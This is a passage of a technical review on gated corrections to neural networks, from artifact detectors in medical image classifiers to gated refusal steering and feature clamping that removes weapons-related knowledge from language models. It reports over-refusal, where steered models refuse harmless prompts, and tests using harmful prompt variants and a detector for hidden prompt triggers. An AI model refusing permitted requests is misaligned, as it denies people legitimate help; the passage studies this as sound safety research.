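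In a test on short biographies, Kuzmin and colleagues found that erasing gender for the 15% of predictions that would change most lowered their score three times as much as erasing it for a random 15%. This is a rough guide to artifact detectors, because the rule in the test selects predictions directly by the size of the change. The test shows what happens when selection is closely tied to harm, but it doesn't measure how closely an artifact detector's selections are tied to harm.

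### Clean images that look like the artifact

In the histograms by Bareeva and colleagues, the clean images far along the green box direction were class 1 birds, and those far along the reflection direction were photographs with pale or white skin. Bareeva and colleagues note that such skin features could matter to the diagnosis, so suppressing them may be undesirable.

A gate that thresholded this direction would produce many of its false alarms in these groups. But the R-ClArC detector uses classifier weights instead of this direction, so the histograms do not show which clean images it flags.

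The published accuracies allow an indirect check. Dividing the clean-accuracy loss under the detector gate by the loss under always-on suppression gives the share of the harm that remains. If false alarms were random, this share would equal the false positive rate. The closest available figure to that rate is the detectors' error on held-out images, which also counts missed artifacts.

| Dataset and network | Loss, always on | Loss, detector gate | Share left | Held-out detector error |
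|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-box birds, ResNet18 | 58.7 | 1.2 | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Green-box birds, VGG16 | 38.9 | 3.6 | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Green-box birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0% | 9.9% |
| Skin, ResNet18 | 22.3 | 0.3 | 1.3% | 0–4.1% |
| Skin, VGG16 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 1.9% | 0–6.6% |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 33.8 | 1.8 | 5.3% | 0–8.2% |

The losses are in percentage points, and the skin rows give the range over three detectors. The share left never exceeds the worst detector's error rate, so the figures show no sign that false alarms fell mainly on the most vulnerable images. That could still have happened, because most of the held-out errors may have been missed artifacts, which would make the FPR lower than these error rates.

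The count is more precise for the birds, since the test set had 100 birds of each class and the green box appeared on 33 birds of class 0. In ResNet18, suppression turns every class 1 bird into class 0, so each class 1 bird that the detector flags becomes an error. The gate reduced the number of correct answers by a net two, so the detector flagged only about two of the 100 class 1 birds, those that lay far along the suppression direction. It found at least 28 of the 33 green boxes. In this network, the detector errors did not fall on the group that suppression harms most.

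VGG16 did worse. Suppression makes it classify every bird as class 1, so the vulnerable clean birds are the 67 of class 0, and the gate made it misclassify about six of them, or 9%. These errors may have occurred because every bird with a green box was of the class 0 species, so a detector trained to find the box could also have learned to respond to the species.

### What a detector learns besides the artifact

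A theorem supports this suspicion. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied linear classifiers trained to recognise a concept from a network's activations. They assumed that the network encodes the concept and the task in separate numbers, and that the concept's numbers are enough to recognise it without error. They proved that even under these favourable conditions, the trained classifier will use the task's numbers if these help to separate the examples that are hardest to classify.

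For example, a layer might have two neurons, one for the artifact and one for the task. In the training data, images with the artifact have activations (1, 0.5) and clean ones have (−1, −0.5). The artifact neuron alone separates the two groups with a margin of 1 on each side of the boundary. A detector with weights proportional to (1, 0.5) separates them with a margin of 1.12, and training favours the wider margin. A clean image with strong task evidence might have activations (−1, 2.5). Its artifact neuron has the ordinary clean value, but the detector flags it because its score is −1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.25, which is above zero.

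The harm from the false alarm depends on the suppression direction. Suppressing along the detector's own tilted direction moves the image to (−2.2, 1.9) and removes part of the valid evidence. Suppressing along the true artifact direction, (1, 0), leaves the image unchanged because it is already at the clean mean along that direction.

Kumar and colleagues also tested removal with the tilted direction. They trained text classifiers that did not use a given concept, so removing it perfectly would have changed nothing. They then applied a method that repeatedly trains a concept classifier and projects out its weight vector. On pairs of sentences in which one may contradict the other, the text classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the task label were correlated, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. In a synthetic test, the classifier depended on the concept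 more after about seven projections than it had at the start.

Bareeva and colleagues cite this work as a reason to apply suppression selectively. The theorem applies to R-ClArC because its detector is a linear classifier trained on images in which the artifact and the class occur together. R-ClArC avoids the collapse, since it projects only once and along the pattern direction.

Photographs of ordinary objects show the same tendency. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on false alarms recognised objects almost as well as standard ones. When they swapped the backgrounds of the test images, the standard classifiers' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. False alarms from a detector that relies on backgrounds in this way are mostly images of the right scenery without the object. Green boxes or timestamps that experimenters paste at random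 have no typical scenery, so this problem should be milder for planted artifacts than for natural ones.

The tendency may grow as the artifact becomes more closely tied to one class. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (ACL 2026 student paper), Singh trained two small language models to judge the sentiment of sentences. Some of the negative training sentences were in capitals and the matching positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training sentences followed this pattern, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% in a Llama model and from 91.8% to 60.2% in a Gemma model. Singh then trained one linear classifier for sentiment and one for the shortcut in each layer. In the deep layers, the two classifiers' weight vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3.

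If an artifact's direction partly aligns with a class's direction, the detector will tend to flag clean inputs of that class, which are also the inputs that suppression may cause the model to get wrong. Not every shortcut overlaps with a class this way. When the shortcut was a speaker tag in front of the sentence, a classifier could recognise the tag almost perfectly, yet the tag's direction was much closer to a right angle with the sentiment direction.

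Singh reports that the overlap rises with the loss of accuracy, but the published curves track it during training with 99% biased sentences, not across different shares of biased sentences. The size of the overlap is also only loosely related to the size of the loss. In the Llama model, the cosine similarity was roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for both the speaker tag and a natural shortcut based on shared words, but the accuracy gap was 30 points for the tag and 15 for the shared words. Penalizing the overlap during training raised clean accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases with capitals or shared words. Such uniform gains are improbable, so the result needs independent confirmation.

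### Using a different direction, layer or model

Supporters of gating can reply that nothing forces a gate to use the suppression direction. In the normal model, let s be the detector's score for a clean image, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between s and t across clean images. The images that the gate flags then carry this share of the squared displacement:

1 − Φ(c) + ρ² c φ(c)

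At a threshold of 2, the share of squared displacement that falls on false alarms is 2.3% plus ρ² times 10.8%. If the detector and the suppression use the same direction, ρ = 1 and the share is 13.1%. At ρ = 0.5 it falls to 5.0%, and at ρ = 0 it is 2.3% because false alarms are unrelated to displacement.

In the earlier example of band-aids and lighting, ρ can be small. The best detector cancels the lighting, but suppression acts on the first neuron, where lighting moves clean images a long way. If each neuron also has independent noise a tenth as large as the lighting effect, ρ is only 0.07, because the detector's false alarms come from the noise while the large displacements come from the lighting.

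Giving the detector a different direction cannot help when a clean feature mimics the artifact, as pale skin did in the two-neuron example. The detector's score and the displacement then rise together, whatever the detector's weights.

In experiments on language models, the directions that detect well often differ from those that control well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weight vector (detecting) with the pattern direction (controlling) for 150 classifiers in two models. Their median cosine similarity was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The pattern direction almost coincided with the difference of means (0.99). *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found similarities of 0.01 to 0.09 between directions that detect certain values and directions that change how strongly a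 model emphasises them, no higher than for random directions.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions ranging from the best linear separator to the difference of means. They compared how well each direction detected a concept and how strongly it changed the model's behaviour when the side effect on unrelated text was held fixed. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for changing behaviour was either the best direction for detection or one closer to the difference of means.

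These similarities are only indirect evidence about gates. Two directions at right angles can still give correlated scores if the features they respond to often occur together, so a low cosine similarity does not guarantee a low ρ. A direct test would require suppressing the artifact in the clean images that the detector flags and in an equally large random sample of clean images, then comparing the losses. No published study of artifact suppression appears to have done this. The closest evidence is the count of class 1 birds in ResNet18, where the detector's weight vector was far from the suppression direction and its errors included few of the vulnerable birds.

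Using separate directions for detection and suppression also has a drawback. Missed artifacts do less harm when the direction is shared, whereas a detector with different weights can miss images in which the artifact strongly misleads the network. This may have happened with the pasted reflections in VGG16, where the detector gate recovered only about a fifth of the gain from always-on suppression. In that network, the pattern direction had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the change that a pasted reflection causes, the highest for any artifact and network in the 2024 measurements. Bareeva and colleagues did not test a gate based on the pattern direction. It might well have found those reflections, but it might also have flagged more pale skin.

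Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit when they used one direction to flag questions and another to make a model say "I don't know" more often. Gating the second direction on the first protected answers that were already correct. Their test also required the gated version to keep at least 80% of the extra "don't know" answers on questions where the model was wrong and uncertain, and only one of three models passed. Since correct answers were protected, the other two presumably failed because the gate missed too many of the uncertain errors.

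Moving the detector to another layer or another model would give it information that the suppression layer may lack. Bareeva and colleagues placed the detector and the suppression in the last convolutional layer, and there seems to be no published comparison with other arrangements. Changing the layer can make detection worse. In VGG16, a linear classifier recognised pacemakers much less well in an early layer than in a later one. Later layers are not always safer, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that the layer with the most accurate classifier may represent the concept less faithfully.

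If the problem comes from the data, a separate network trained on the same photographs would have it too. If band-aids appear only beside benign moles, any detector can learn that benign moles make a band-aid likelier. Changing the training images is more promising. Kumar and colleagues trained their reference concept classifiers on examples with a single task label, so that the label could not help predict the concept. Training an artifact detector on images from a single class would likewise remove the cues that distinguish the classes, but not clean features such as pale skin that resemble the artifact within a class.

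## Whether the detector still works on data it was not tuned on

Researchers measure a detector's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) on images whose artifacts they know, but its errors cause harm on images that arrive later. Both rates can change if those images come from another hospital or camera, or show the artifact in a new setting.

### Detection on images from the same source

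The most detailed detection figures for image classifiers come from the 2025 retrieval experiment in *Ensuring medical AI safety*. For each artifact, the researchers trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on one layer's activations, then ranked unseen test images by how far their activations lay along the SVM's weight vector. A good detector ranks images with the artifact highest.

The experiment reports average precision (AP) as well as AUROC. For each image with the artifact, precision is the share of images ranked at or above it that contain the artifact. AP is the mean of these shares. AUROC barely changes when a few clean images rank first, but AP falls sharply. For example, if 20 of 1,000 images contain the artifact and a detector ranks 20 clean images above them and the rest below, its AUROC is still 0.98, but its AP is 0.32.

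The table gives AUROC and then AP for four convolutional layers of VGG16 and the last layer of the vision transformer (ViT).

| Artifact | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Ruler | 0.99 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| Black circle (planted) | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.97 / 0.83 |
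| Timestamp (planted) | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.63 | 0.98 / 0.74 | 0.98 / 0.43 | 0.99 / 0.90 |
| Pacemaker | 0.70 / 0.16 | 0.91 / 0.62 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.47 |
| Brightness (planted) | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

For pacemakers in layer 4 of VGG16, AP was only 0.16, so many clean X-rays ranked above those with pacemakers. In ResNet50, AP for pacemakers was 0.26 in the first block and 0.83 in the third. Timestamps showed the opposite pattern in VGG16, with the highest AP in layer 4 and the lowest in layer 13. A gate for several artifacts may therefore need to use a different layer for each, whereas Bareeva and colleagues used the last convolutional layer for all of them.

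Layer 13 contained the timestamp's signal. The best single neuron there, chosen on validation images, reached an AP of 0.83, against 0.43 for the classifier that used every neuron. The researchers had planted the timestamp only in images that showed disease, so the classifier had probably learned something besides the timestamp.

Some apparent errors came from the labels. The researchers displayed images labelled clean that the detector ranked in the top 1% of that group. For rulers, pacemakers and skin markers, these images did contain the artifact, including ink so faint that annotators had overlooked it. The supposedly clean images in the planted-artifact tests also included natural black circles and timestamps. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a study of how to find the shortcuts a network uses, excluded 795 of the 25,331 ISIC2019 images because they contained a natural black circle. If someone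 labelled these images clean, a perfect detector would appear to have an FPR of about 3%. Incomplete labels also hide missed artifacts, because a detector that fails to flag an unlabelled artifact appears to be correct.

*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) provides newer, better labels for ISIC 2019. The team labelled ink marks and vignetting (dark corners) by systematic manual review. They labelled hair and rulers with a partly automatic method built on their own neural network, so those labels may share some of a network's mistakes.

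### Images from a new source

The retrieval experiment drew its training and test images from the same collections, so it does not show how well the detectors work on other data. Detectors of AI-generated images give some indication. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) tested classifiers that use CLIP's image features to tell these images from real photographs. Their mean AP was 0.98 on images like those in the training data but dropped sharply on other datasets and other families of generators. A different detector, trained on images from many generators, transferred well. Band-aids probably vary less than the traces that different generators leave, so artifact detectors may degrade less on new data, but training on varied images should still help.

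Two recent projects on chest drains in X-rays had to rely on a detector on new data. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so classifiers can mistake them for evidence of one. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), the drain detector had 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on held-out images, so all its errors there were false alarms. The researchers then used it to label X-rays from every external collection in the study, without checking the labels by hand.

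The drain detector in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.84 on a balanced set of 60 images, so few that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.94. The researchers kept only X-rays whose scores fell in the top or bottom tenth of the validation scores, which would be about a fifth of the images if the new scores had the same distribution. Discarding the rest is sensible when building a dataset, but a gate has to make a decision for every image.

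### A gate that never fired where it was needed

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) describes a gate that passed its calibration and then failed completely. The gate was used on a small language model (25.7 million parameters) that answers synthetic puzzles about cause and effect. Each puzzle presents evidence about an invented world and asks what would happen if someone changed one variable. In some worlds the correlation in the evidence misrepresents the causal effect, and the model follows the correlation even though a classifier can read the causal structure from its activations.

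Xun tried to correct these answers by adding a direction to the model's activations whenever a detector flagged such a world. The detector compressed the activations to eight numbers and applied logistic regression to them. Xun set all the pass marks before collecting any test data.

Calibration used 40 worlds, split into groups of 24, 8 and 8, with three random seeds. On the validation worlds, the detector flagged half the cases that needed correction and raised no false alarms. On new worlds, it flagged none of 2,400 answers that needed correction. It also flagged 6.9 to 7.3% of the answers in ordinary worlds, above Xun's limit of 2%.

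The false alarms did little measurable damage. In ordinary worlds, the slope relating the model's answers to the true effects changed by only 0.004, well within the limit of 0.05, although Xun calls intervention there harmful. The missed cases mattered more, because they left the gated model identical to the uncorrected one wherever correction was needed.

Calibration could not have revealed either problem reliably. Only 9 of the 40 worlds needed correction, so a group of eight would contain about two of them and six ordinary worlds. A detector with a true FPR of 7% would raise no alarm on six ordinary worlds about 65% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 2% would require about 149 ordinary worlds without a false alarm.

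More worlds of the same kind would have improved the FPR estimate but would not have exposed the missed cases. The new worlds that needed correction differed from those in the calibration set, and Xun concludes that the detector had learned to recognise the calibration examples rather than the need for correction.

An earlier detector that Xun trained, a small neural network, did poorly on kinds of data left out of its training. It separated families of worlds with an AUROC of 0.962, but when Xun left one family out of training and tested on it, AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.66. On an outside benchmark of causal questions, AUROC was between 0.02 and 0.29, so the ranking was largely reversed. For skin photographs, the equivalent test would leave all the images from one hospital or camera out of training and test on them.

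The failure was also hard to notice. Performance in ordinary worlds looked normal, and Xun at first logged that the correction had disturbed the model without helping it. Records of individual answers later showed that the correction had never run on the cases that needed it. Xun then removed the gate and corrected every answer. When the true effect was zero, the effect the model reported fell from 0.38 to 0.26, still far above the target of 0.08, so even a perfect detector would not have met the goal.

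This was a single small model, and Xun's correction adds a direction, whereas R-ClArC removes one. But skin datasets can have the same gap as Xun's calibration set. An artifact does most harm when it appears with the wrong class, such as a coloured patch beside a melanoma. The collection that Nauta and colleagues used has no such image, so no random split of it can be used to measure how often a detector misses patches beside melanomas. A detector that relied partly on signs of a benign mole would miss many of them. The link between patch and class may also be absent at a clinic that uses the model, as *ICON decomposition* points out for shortcuts in general. Researchers can paste artifacts into images of the missing class, but pasted artifacts may not resemble natural ones. This may be why the VGG16 reflection detector seems to have missed most of the reflections in the 2024 test.

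### A gate that changed too much

Xun's gate hardly ever fired, but the opposite failure is possible even on familiar data. Chai and colleagues trained their gate for skin conductance on recordings in which experts had marked movement artifacts and supplied a corrected signal. The gate adds a correction r to the signal x, weighted by the estimated probability p of an artifact:

x + p × r

This continuous gate changed 99.8% of all samples because p is rarely exactly zero, although experts had marked only 10.75% as artifacts. A binary version that corrected only samples the detector classified as artifacts still changed 25.0%. Even if it caught every artifact, it altered about 16% of the clean samples.

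The continuous gate brought the signal closer to the experts' version, reducing average error inside the marked stretches by 17.8%. All of that improvement came from the 21 recordings that one expert had annotated, where error fell by 27.6%. In the 22 that another expert had annotated, average error did not fall. Because the two experts annotated different recordings, either the annotators or the recordings could explain the difference.

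The correction also damaged the brief peaks that accompany arousal, which are usually what researchers want from such a signal. Chai and colleagues detected peaks in each signal and matched them to peaks in the experts' version. The F1 score was 0.898 for the raw signal and 0.867 for the gated one, and it fell in all 43 recordings. The binary gate also lowered F1, and did not differ significantly from the continuous gate in F1 or in error, so correcting fewer samples was not enough to protect the peaks.

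The researchers picked two recordings to illustrate failures. In the one with many artifacts, the gate moved the signal away from the experts' version inside the marked stretches. In the one with few artifacts, it altered stretches that the experts had left unmarked.

New data did not cause these problems, since F1 fell in the training recordings as well. Detection also held up on the benchmark's test recordings, with a median AUROC of 0.926 against 0.948 for training. The gate's transfer to virtual-reality recordings is harder to judge, because no expert had marked artifacts there, so nobody could measure the FPR or FNR. The only available check was performance on the final task, where none of the five classifiers improved with the gated signal and two became significantly less accurate, by 1.0 and 1.35 points. A clinic that installed R-ClArC without labelling any of its own images would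 also be unable to measure the detector's FPR or FNR on them.

This gate's error rates do not predict those of artifact detectors for photographs, because the gate reads a raw signal instead of a network's activations and applies a learned correction instead of a fixed projection.

### What the detector learned as clean

A detector's false alarms can also depend on which clean examples its developers trained it on. Moutselos and Maglogiannis trained a network to remove noise from patches of normal tissue on microscope slides, and their detector flags regions where the network does this badly. These include kinds of normal tissue that were missing from the training data.

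To build the pool, a program first has to separate tissue from bare glass. The usual method selects areas with strong colour, so it misses normal tissue with large clear spaces, such as fat and parts of the lung. The researchers replaced it with a method that responds to texture and compared the resulting detectors on 16 annotated slides, training each detector on 12 and testing it on the other four.

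On clean slides, the share of tissue that the detector flagged fell from 10.2% to 1.6%, and on one fat-rich breast slide it fell from 47% to 7%. The larger pool did not explain the gain, since a random subset the size of the old pool worked just as well. A third way of finding tissue admitted slightly more tissue with clear spaces, and the detector based on it flagged 0.9%.

With the new pool, the detector found 67% of out-of-focus pixels, up from 66%, and 58% of pen marks, up from 52%. The new pool also removed false alarms, but the detector still found only 15% of tissue folds and 10% of air bubbles.

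Ordinary testing could have hidden much of the problem, because the original procedure used the same colour-based method to choose tissue for training and for scoring. Much of the tissue the detector had never seen was therefore left out of its evaluation. A gate for skin photographs can have the same flaw. If a filter removes images with unusual skin from both the training set and the held-out set, the measured FPR will not include false alarms on such skin.

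The repair did not carry over well to other centres. On 55 clean images from an outside collection, the new pool reduced the flagged share from 22.6% to 17.7%, and the confidence interval for the ratio just included no change. The comparable share on the original slides was 1.2%. Differences in staining did not explain the gap. The effect also depended on the detector. A detector that compared tissue with its nearest match in the training pool improved only from 10.6% to 9.0%. It also flagged 98% of a frozen section, while the first detector flagged 7% of the same section.

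R-ClArC's detector learns from images with and without the artifact, so it won't necessarily flag every unfamiliar clean image. But its training doesn't determine how it scores kinds of images it never saw, so its response to them is hard to predict.

### Recalibration, monitoring and expert review

Choosing a new threshold on local data can fix a detector only if its score still ranks inputs correctly. *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector for hidden triggers in prompts to language models, met that condition. Its scores for harmless prompts varied with the type of task, so a threshold set on one type could be badly wrong for another. But prompts with triggers still scored lower on average than harmless ones of every type, and in the hardest case AUROC was 0.874. The paper recommends setting the threshold on a representative sample of the prompts the system will receive.

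The size of the drift varies between systems. In *BELIEFRAG* (2026), a question-answering system that uses a score to decide when it has enough evidence, the median score differed by up to 0.352 between datasets, and calibration cut this to 0.048. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) recalibrated a gate separately on six benchmarks and found similar thresholds, between 3.18 and 4.12 for a target rate of 1%. This similarity does not show how often one fixed threshold would fire on the other benchmarks.

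Recalibration would not have helped Xun's earlier detector, whose ranking reversed on outside questions. It also did not remove the gap between centres in the slide study. A rule recomputed the threshold from the new slides' scores, without labels, but the detector still flagged 17.7% of clean tissue.

A safeguard that takes less work is to monitor how often the gate fires. Xun recommends that developers of any gated system report this count on the data the system will face. *BELIEFRAG* reported it for a gate that responds to conflicting evidence, which fired on 72% of cases with planted false evidence and 8% of ordinary questions. These figures are informative because the researchers knew which cases had planted evidence. In a clinic, only the overall rate is visible. Xun's failed detector would have produced an overall rate between 0 and 7%, which could be mistaken for the rate of a gate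 that was seldom needed.

The overall flag rate can even stay constant while the gate fails. In the skin example at 10% prevalence, the detector flags 1,350 of 10,000 photographs and the gate produces a net gain of 261 correct answers. If the FPR rises from 5% to 10% and the FNR from 10% to 55% at a new hospital, the detector still flags 1,350 photographs, but the net gain falls to 23. Recomputing the threshold to keep the flag rate constant would not help, because the rate has not changed.

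An expert can find artifacts the detector misses by looking at the images. Bareeva and colleagues suggested that an expert could trigger the correction by hand, but did not test it. *Ensuring medical AI safety* uses experts earlier, when building the detector. They inspect the highest-scoring images that have no artifact label, correct the labels, and retrain the classifier until the labels stop changing. The published examples show that this finds overlooked artifacts, but there is no measurement of how much it improves detection or how much expert time it takes. The method also cannot find artifacts in low-scoring images, which are the ones a gate would miss.

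To find the artifacts the detector misses, a clinic would have to check a random sample of unflagged images. In the example above, 100 of the 8,650 unflagged photographs contain the artifact while the detector works as intended, and 550 contain it after the detector deteriorates. An expert who checked 500 unflagged photographs would expect to find about 6 artifacts in the first case and about 32 in the second.

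## Whether graded or finer gates lower the cost: tests on language models

R-ClArC applies either the full projection or none, even when an image's detector score is close to the threshold. Some of the harm from gating may come from this crude design, and a gate that varied the strength of the correction or corrected only some neurons might do less. Most gating experiments since 2024, including nearly all tests of such gates, use language models.

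### What carries over from image classifiers

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed vector to these activations while the model writes, such as one that makes it more likely to refuse a request. Like P-ClArC, steering makes a fixed kind of change, needs no retraining and can harm performance on inputs that did not need it. Gates for steering make the same two kinds of error as artifact detectors.

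But there is usually no artifact or shortcut. The gate detects a topic or a kind of request, and the correction changes the model's behaviour instead of helping it find the right answer. The benefit, such as more refusals of harmful requests, is harder to weigh against lost accuracy.

Researchers can also adjust the strength of steering by multiplying the vector by any number, whereas P-ClArC has a natural full strength because it moves every image to the clean mean. If a gate protects ordinary inputs, researchers can steer more strongly, so many studies report the gate's benefit as a stronger effect for the same harm rather than as less harm.

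### Refusing harmful requests

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the on/off gate that later studies use as a baseline. A refusal vector on its own makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), adds a second vector, the condition vector, which they estimate from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. The activations h of a new prompt then change as follows:

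h′ = h + f × α × v

Here v is the refusal vector, α is its strength, and f is 1 if h is similar enough to its projection onto the condition vector and 0 otherwise. Once a prompt meets the condition, the model adds v at every later step. A search selects the similarity threshold and the layer where the condition is tested.

In *PatchBench* (October 2026), Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues compared steering with and without this gate, using the same refusal vector at the same strength. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. Another language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five neighbours kept the form of the request but asked for something innocent, and five used its harmful words in an innocent question.

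The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused and the percentage of harmless neighbours that it did not refuse.

| Model | Harmful refused: no steering | Always on | Gated | Harmless answered: no steering | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 | 95.6 | 82.5 | 98.6 | 66.8 | 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 | 89.9 | 67.5 | 99.2 | 63.2 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 88.4 | 81.5 | 97.1 | 47.8 | 70.8 |
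| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 87.1 | 58.5 | 98.8 | 28.4 | 76.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 | 62.5 | 44.6 | 98.6 | 94.5 | 94.6 |

In the four smaller models, the share of harmless neighbours answered fell by 32 to 70 percentage points with always-on steering and by 8 to 26 with gated steering. But gating lost 12% to 42% of the added refusals of harmful prompts. If refusing a harmless prompt and answering a harmful one count as equally bad, gated steering was better as long as less than 54% of prompts were harmful for Qwen and less than 77% for Llama 3.1. The thresholds for the other two models fell in between.

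Always-on steering did little harm to Llama 4 Scout, as with the vision transformer in the 2025 medical tests, so the gate had little to prevent. Gating recovered 0.1 points on harmless neighbours and lost 40% of the refusals that steering had added.

The gate's false alarms fell mostly on prompts that resembled harmful ones. Canesse and colleagues also tested the four smaller models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Always-on steering lowered accuracy by 6 to 22 points, and 1% to 17% of that loss remained with the gate. On the harmless neighbours, 22% to 53% of the loss remained. With the gate, Llama 3.1 lost only 0.07 points on the exam questions, but its refusal rate on the harmless neighbours still rose by 26 points. At least 26% of these neighbours must therefore have triggered the gate, because a prompt that doesn't trigger it gets the same answer as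 it would without steering.

The gate's errors differed between models. Gated Llama 3.1 mostly refused prompts that shared the form of a harmful request, while gated Gemma mostly refused prompts that shared words with one. When Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write the neighbours instead of Mistral Large, the average loss with the gate rose from 18 to 25 points, while the loss with always-on steering stayed at about 46.

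The gated and always-on versions differ only in the gate, except that the gated version may steer fewer layers, because it steers only those after the layer where the gate tests its condition. Some of the lost refusals may come from this weaker steering rather than from prompts that the gate missed.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In a second group of experiments, researchers try to stop a model from using specific knowledge, such as facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. In 2024, Eoin Farrell and colleagues selected features that were common in dangerous texts and rare in others. Whenever one of these features became active on a token, they set it to a fixed negative value (clamping).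 Later papers call this method static clamping, although it changes only active features.

In March 2025, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues tested two conditional versions of feature clamping in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. One version clamps a selected feature only if its activation exceeds a threshold slightly above zero. When any selected feature exceeds the threshold, the other version instead clamps a separate feature associated with refusal. Like R-ClArC, this second version detects with one direction and corrects along another.

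They tested both on Gemma 2 2B with questions from WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. The model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 58.6% to 29.9% with the raised threshold and to 27.2% with the refusal feature; guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on a selection of MMLU questions fell from 57.1% to 55.2% and 53.5%, respectively. The refusal feature removed more of the targeted knowledge but also did more harm elsewhere. The published scores do not include Farrell's original method, so we can't tell from them how much the conditions helped.

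### Counting the tokens that respond

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, base the decision on a whole passage instead of a single token. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, selects about 20 features that are much more active in dangerous texts than in ordinary ones. It then computes the share of a passage's tokens on which at least one of these features is active:

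ρ(x) = (tokens with an active selected feature) / (all tokens in x)

If 90 of a question's 200 tokens activate a selected feature, ρ is 45%. The threshold is the 95th percentile of ρ on ordinary Wikipedia text, so the gate flags about 5% of such text. When ρ is above the threshold, the method clamps all the selected features on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. A single mention of a bacterium in a history article would activate a feature on a few tokens but rarely trigger the gate.

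Muhamed and colleagues tested an instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B on the 522 WMDP biology questions that it answered correctly in every ordering of the four options. They measured general accuracy on 305 MMLU questions chosen the same way, so the unmodified model scored 100% on both sets. For each method, they selected the settings that removed as much dangerous knowledge as possible while keeping at least 99% of general accuracy.

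| Method | Dangerous biology | General accuracy | Dangerous cybersecurity | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static clamping | 59.22 | 99.03 | 52.73 | 99.19 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.64 | 99.34 | 26.74 | 99.73 |

In the biology test, the methods' general accuracy differs by one question. The selection rule held the loss in general accuracy nearly constant, so the advantage appears as more thorough removal. But the methods differ in more than the gate. Dynamic SAE Guardrails also selects features by a different rule, and its best settings clamped 20 features to −500, while the best static settings clamped five to −200.

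An ablation, a test that changes one component at a time, comes closer to isolating the gate's effect. Muhamed and colleagues applied static clamping to the features they had selected and varied the clamp strength from 10 to 500. Above 100, static clamping removed the dangerous knowledge but also lowered general accuracy. With the gate, general accuracy stayed above 99%, and the removal was as good or better. The new features also improved static clamping, leaving accuracy on dangerous questions about 8% lower on average than with Farrell's selection. The features and the gate therefore both contributed to the gap in the table.

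They also varied the threshold between the 60th and 97th percentile of ordinary text. Above the 95th percentile, general accuracy was higher, but more dangerous questions got through. Below the 90th, general accuracy fell more. The trade-off between false alarms and misses therefore remained, although thresholds between the 90th and 95th percentiles kept both low.

These results mostly concern ordinary material that is far from the target. A harder test used BBC news articles as the texts to forget and other BBC articles as the texts to keep. The model's score for knowledge of the first group fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score for the second fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. The researchers set the threshold at the 90th percentile, which allows more false alarms. They did not include static clamping here, so the test shows that the method can separate closely related texts but not how much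 the gate contributed.

### When a gate is guaranteed to be better

Muhamed and colleagues also prove that their gate can dominate static clamping, altering fewer ordinary inputs and just as many target inputs. Static clamping alters every input with ρ above zero, while the gate alters only those with ρ above a threshold τ. The gate therefore dominates if some ordinary inputs and no target inputs have ρ between zero and τ.

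Suppose that 400 of 1,000 ordinary passages activate at least one selected feature, but only 50 do so on more than 20% of their tokens. If every dangerous passage has a ρ above 20%, a gate with a 20% threshold alters 50 ordinary passages instead of 400 and misses no dangerous ones. But if 30 dangerous passages have a ρ of 10%, the gate misses them, and the theorem no longer applies.

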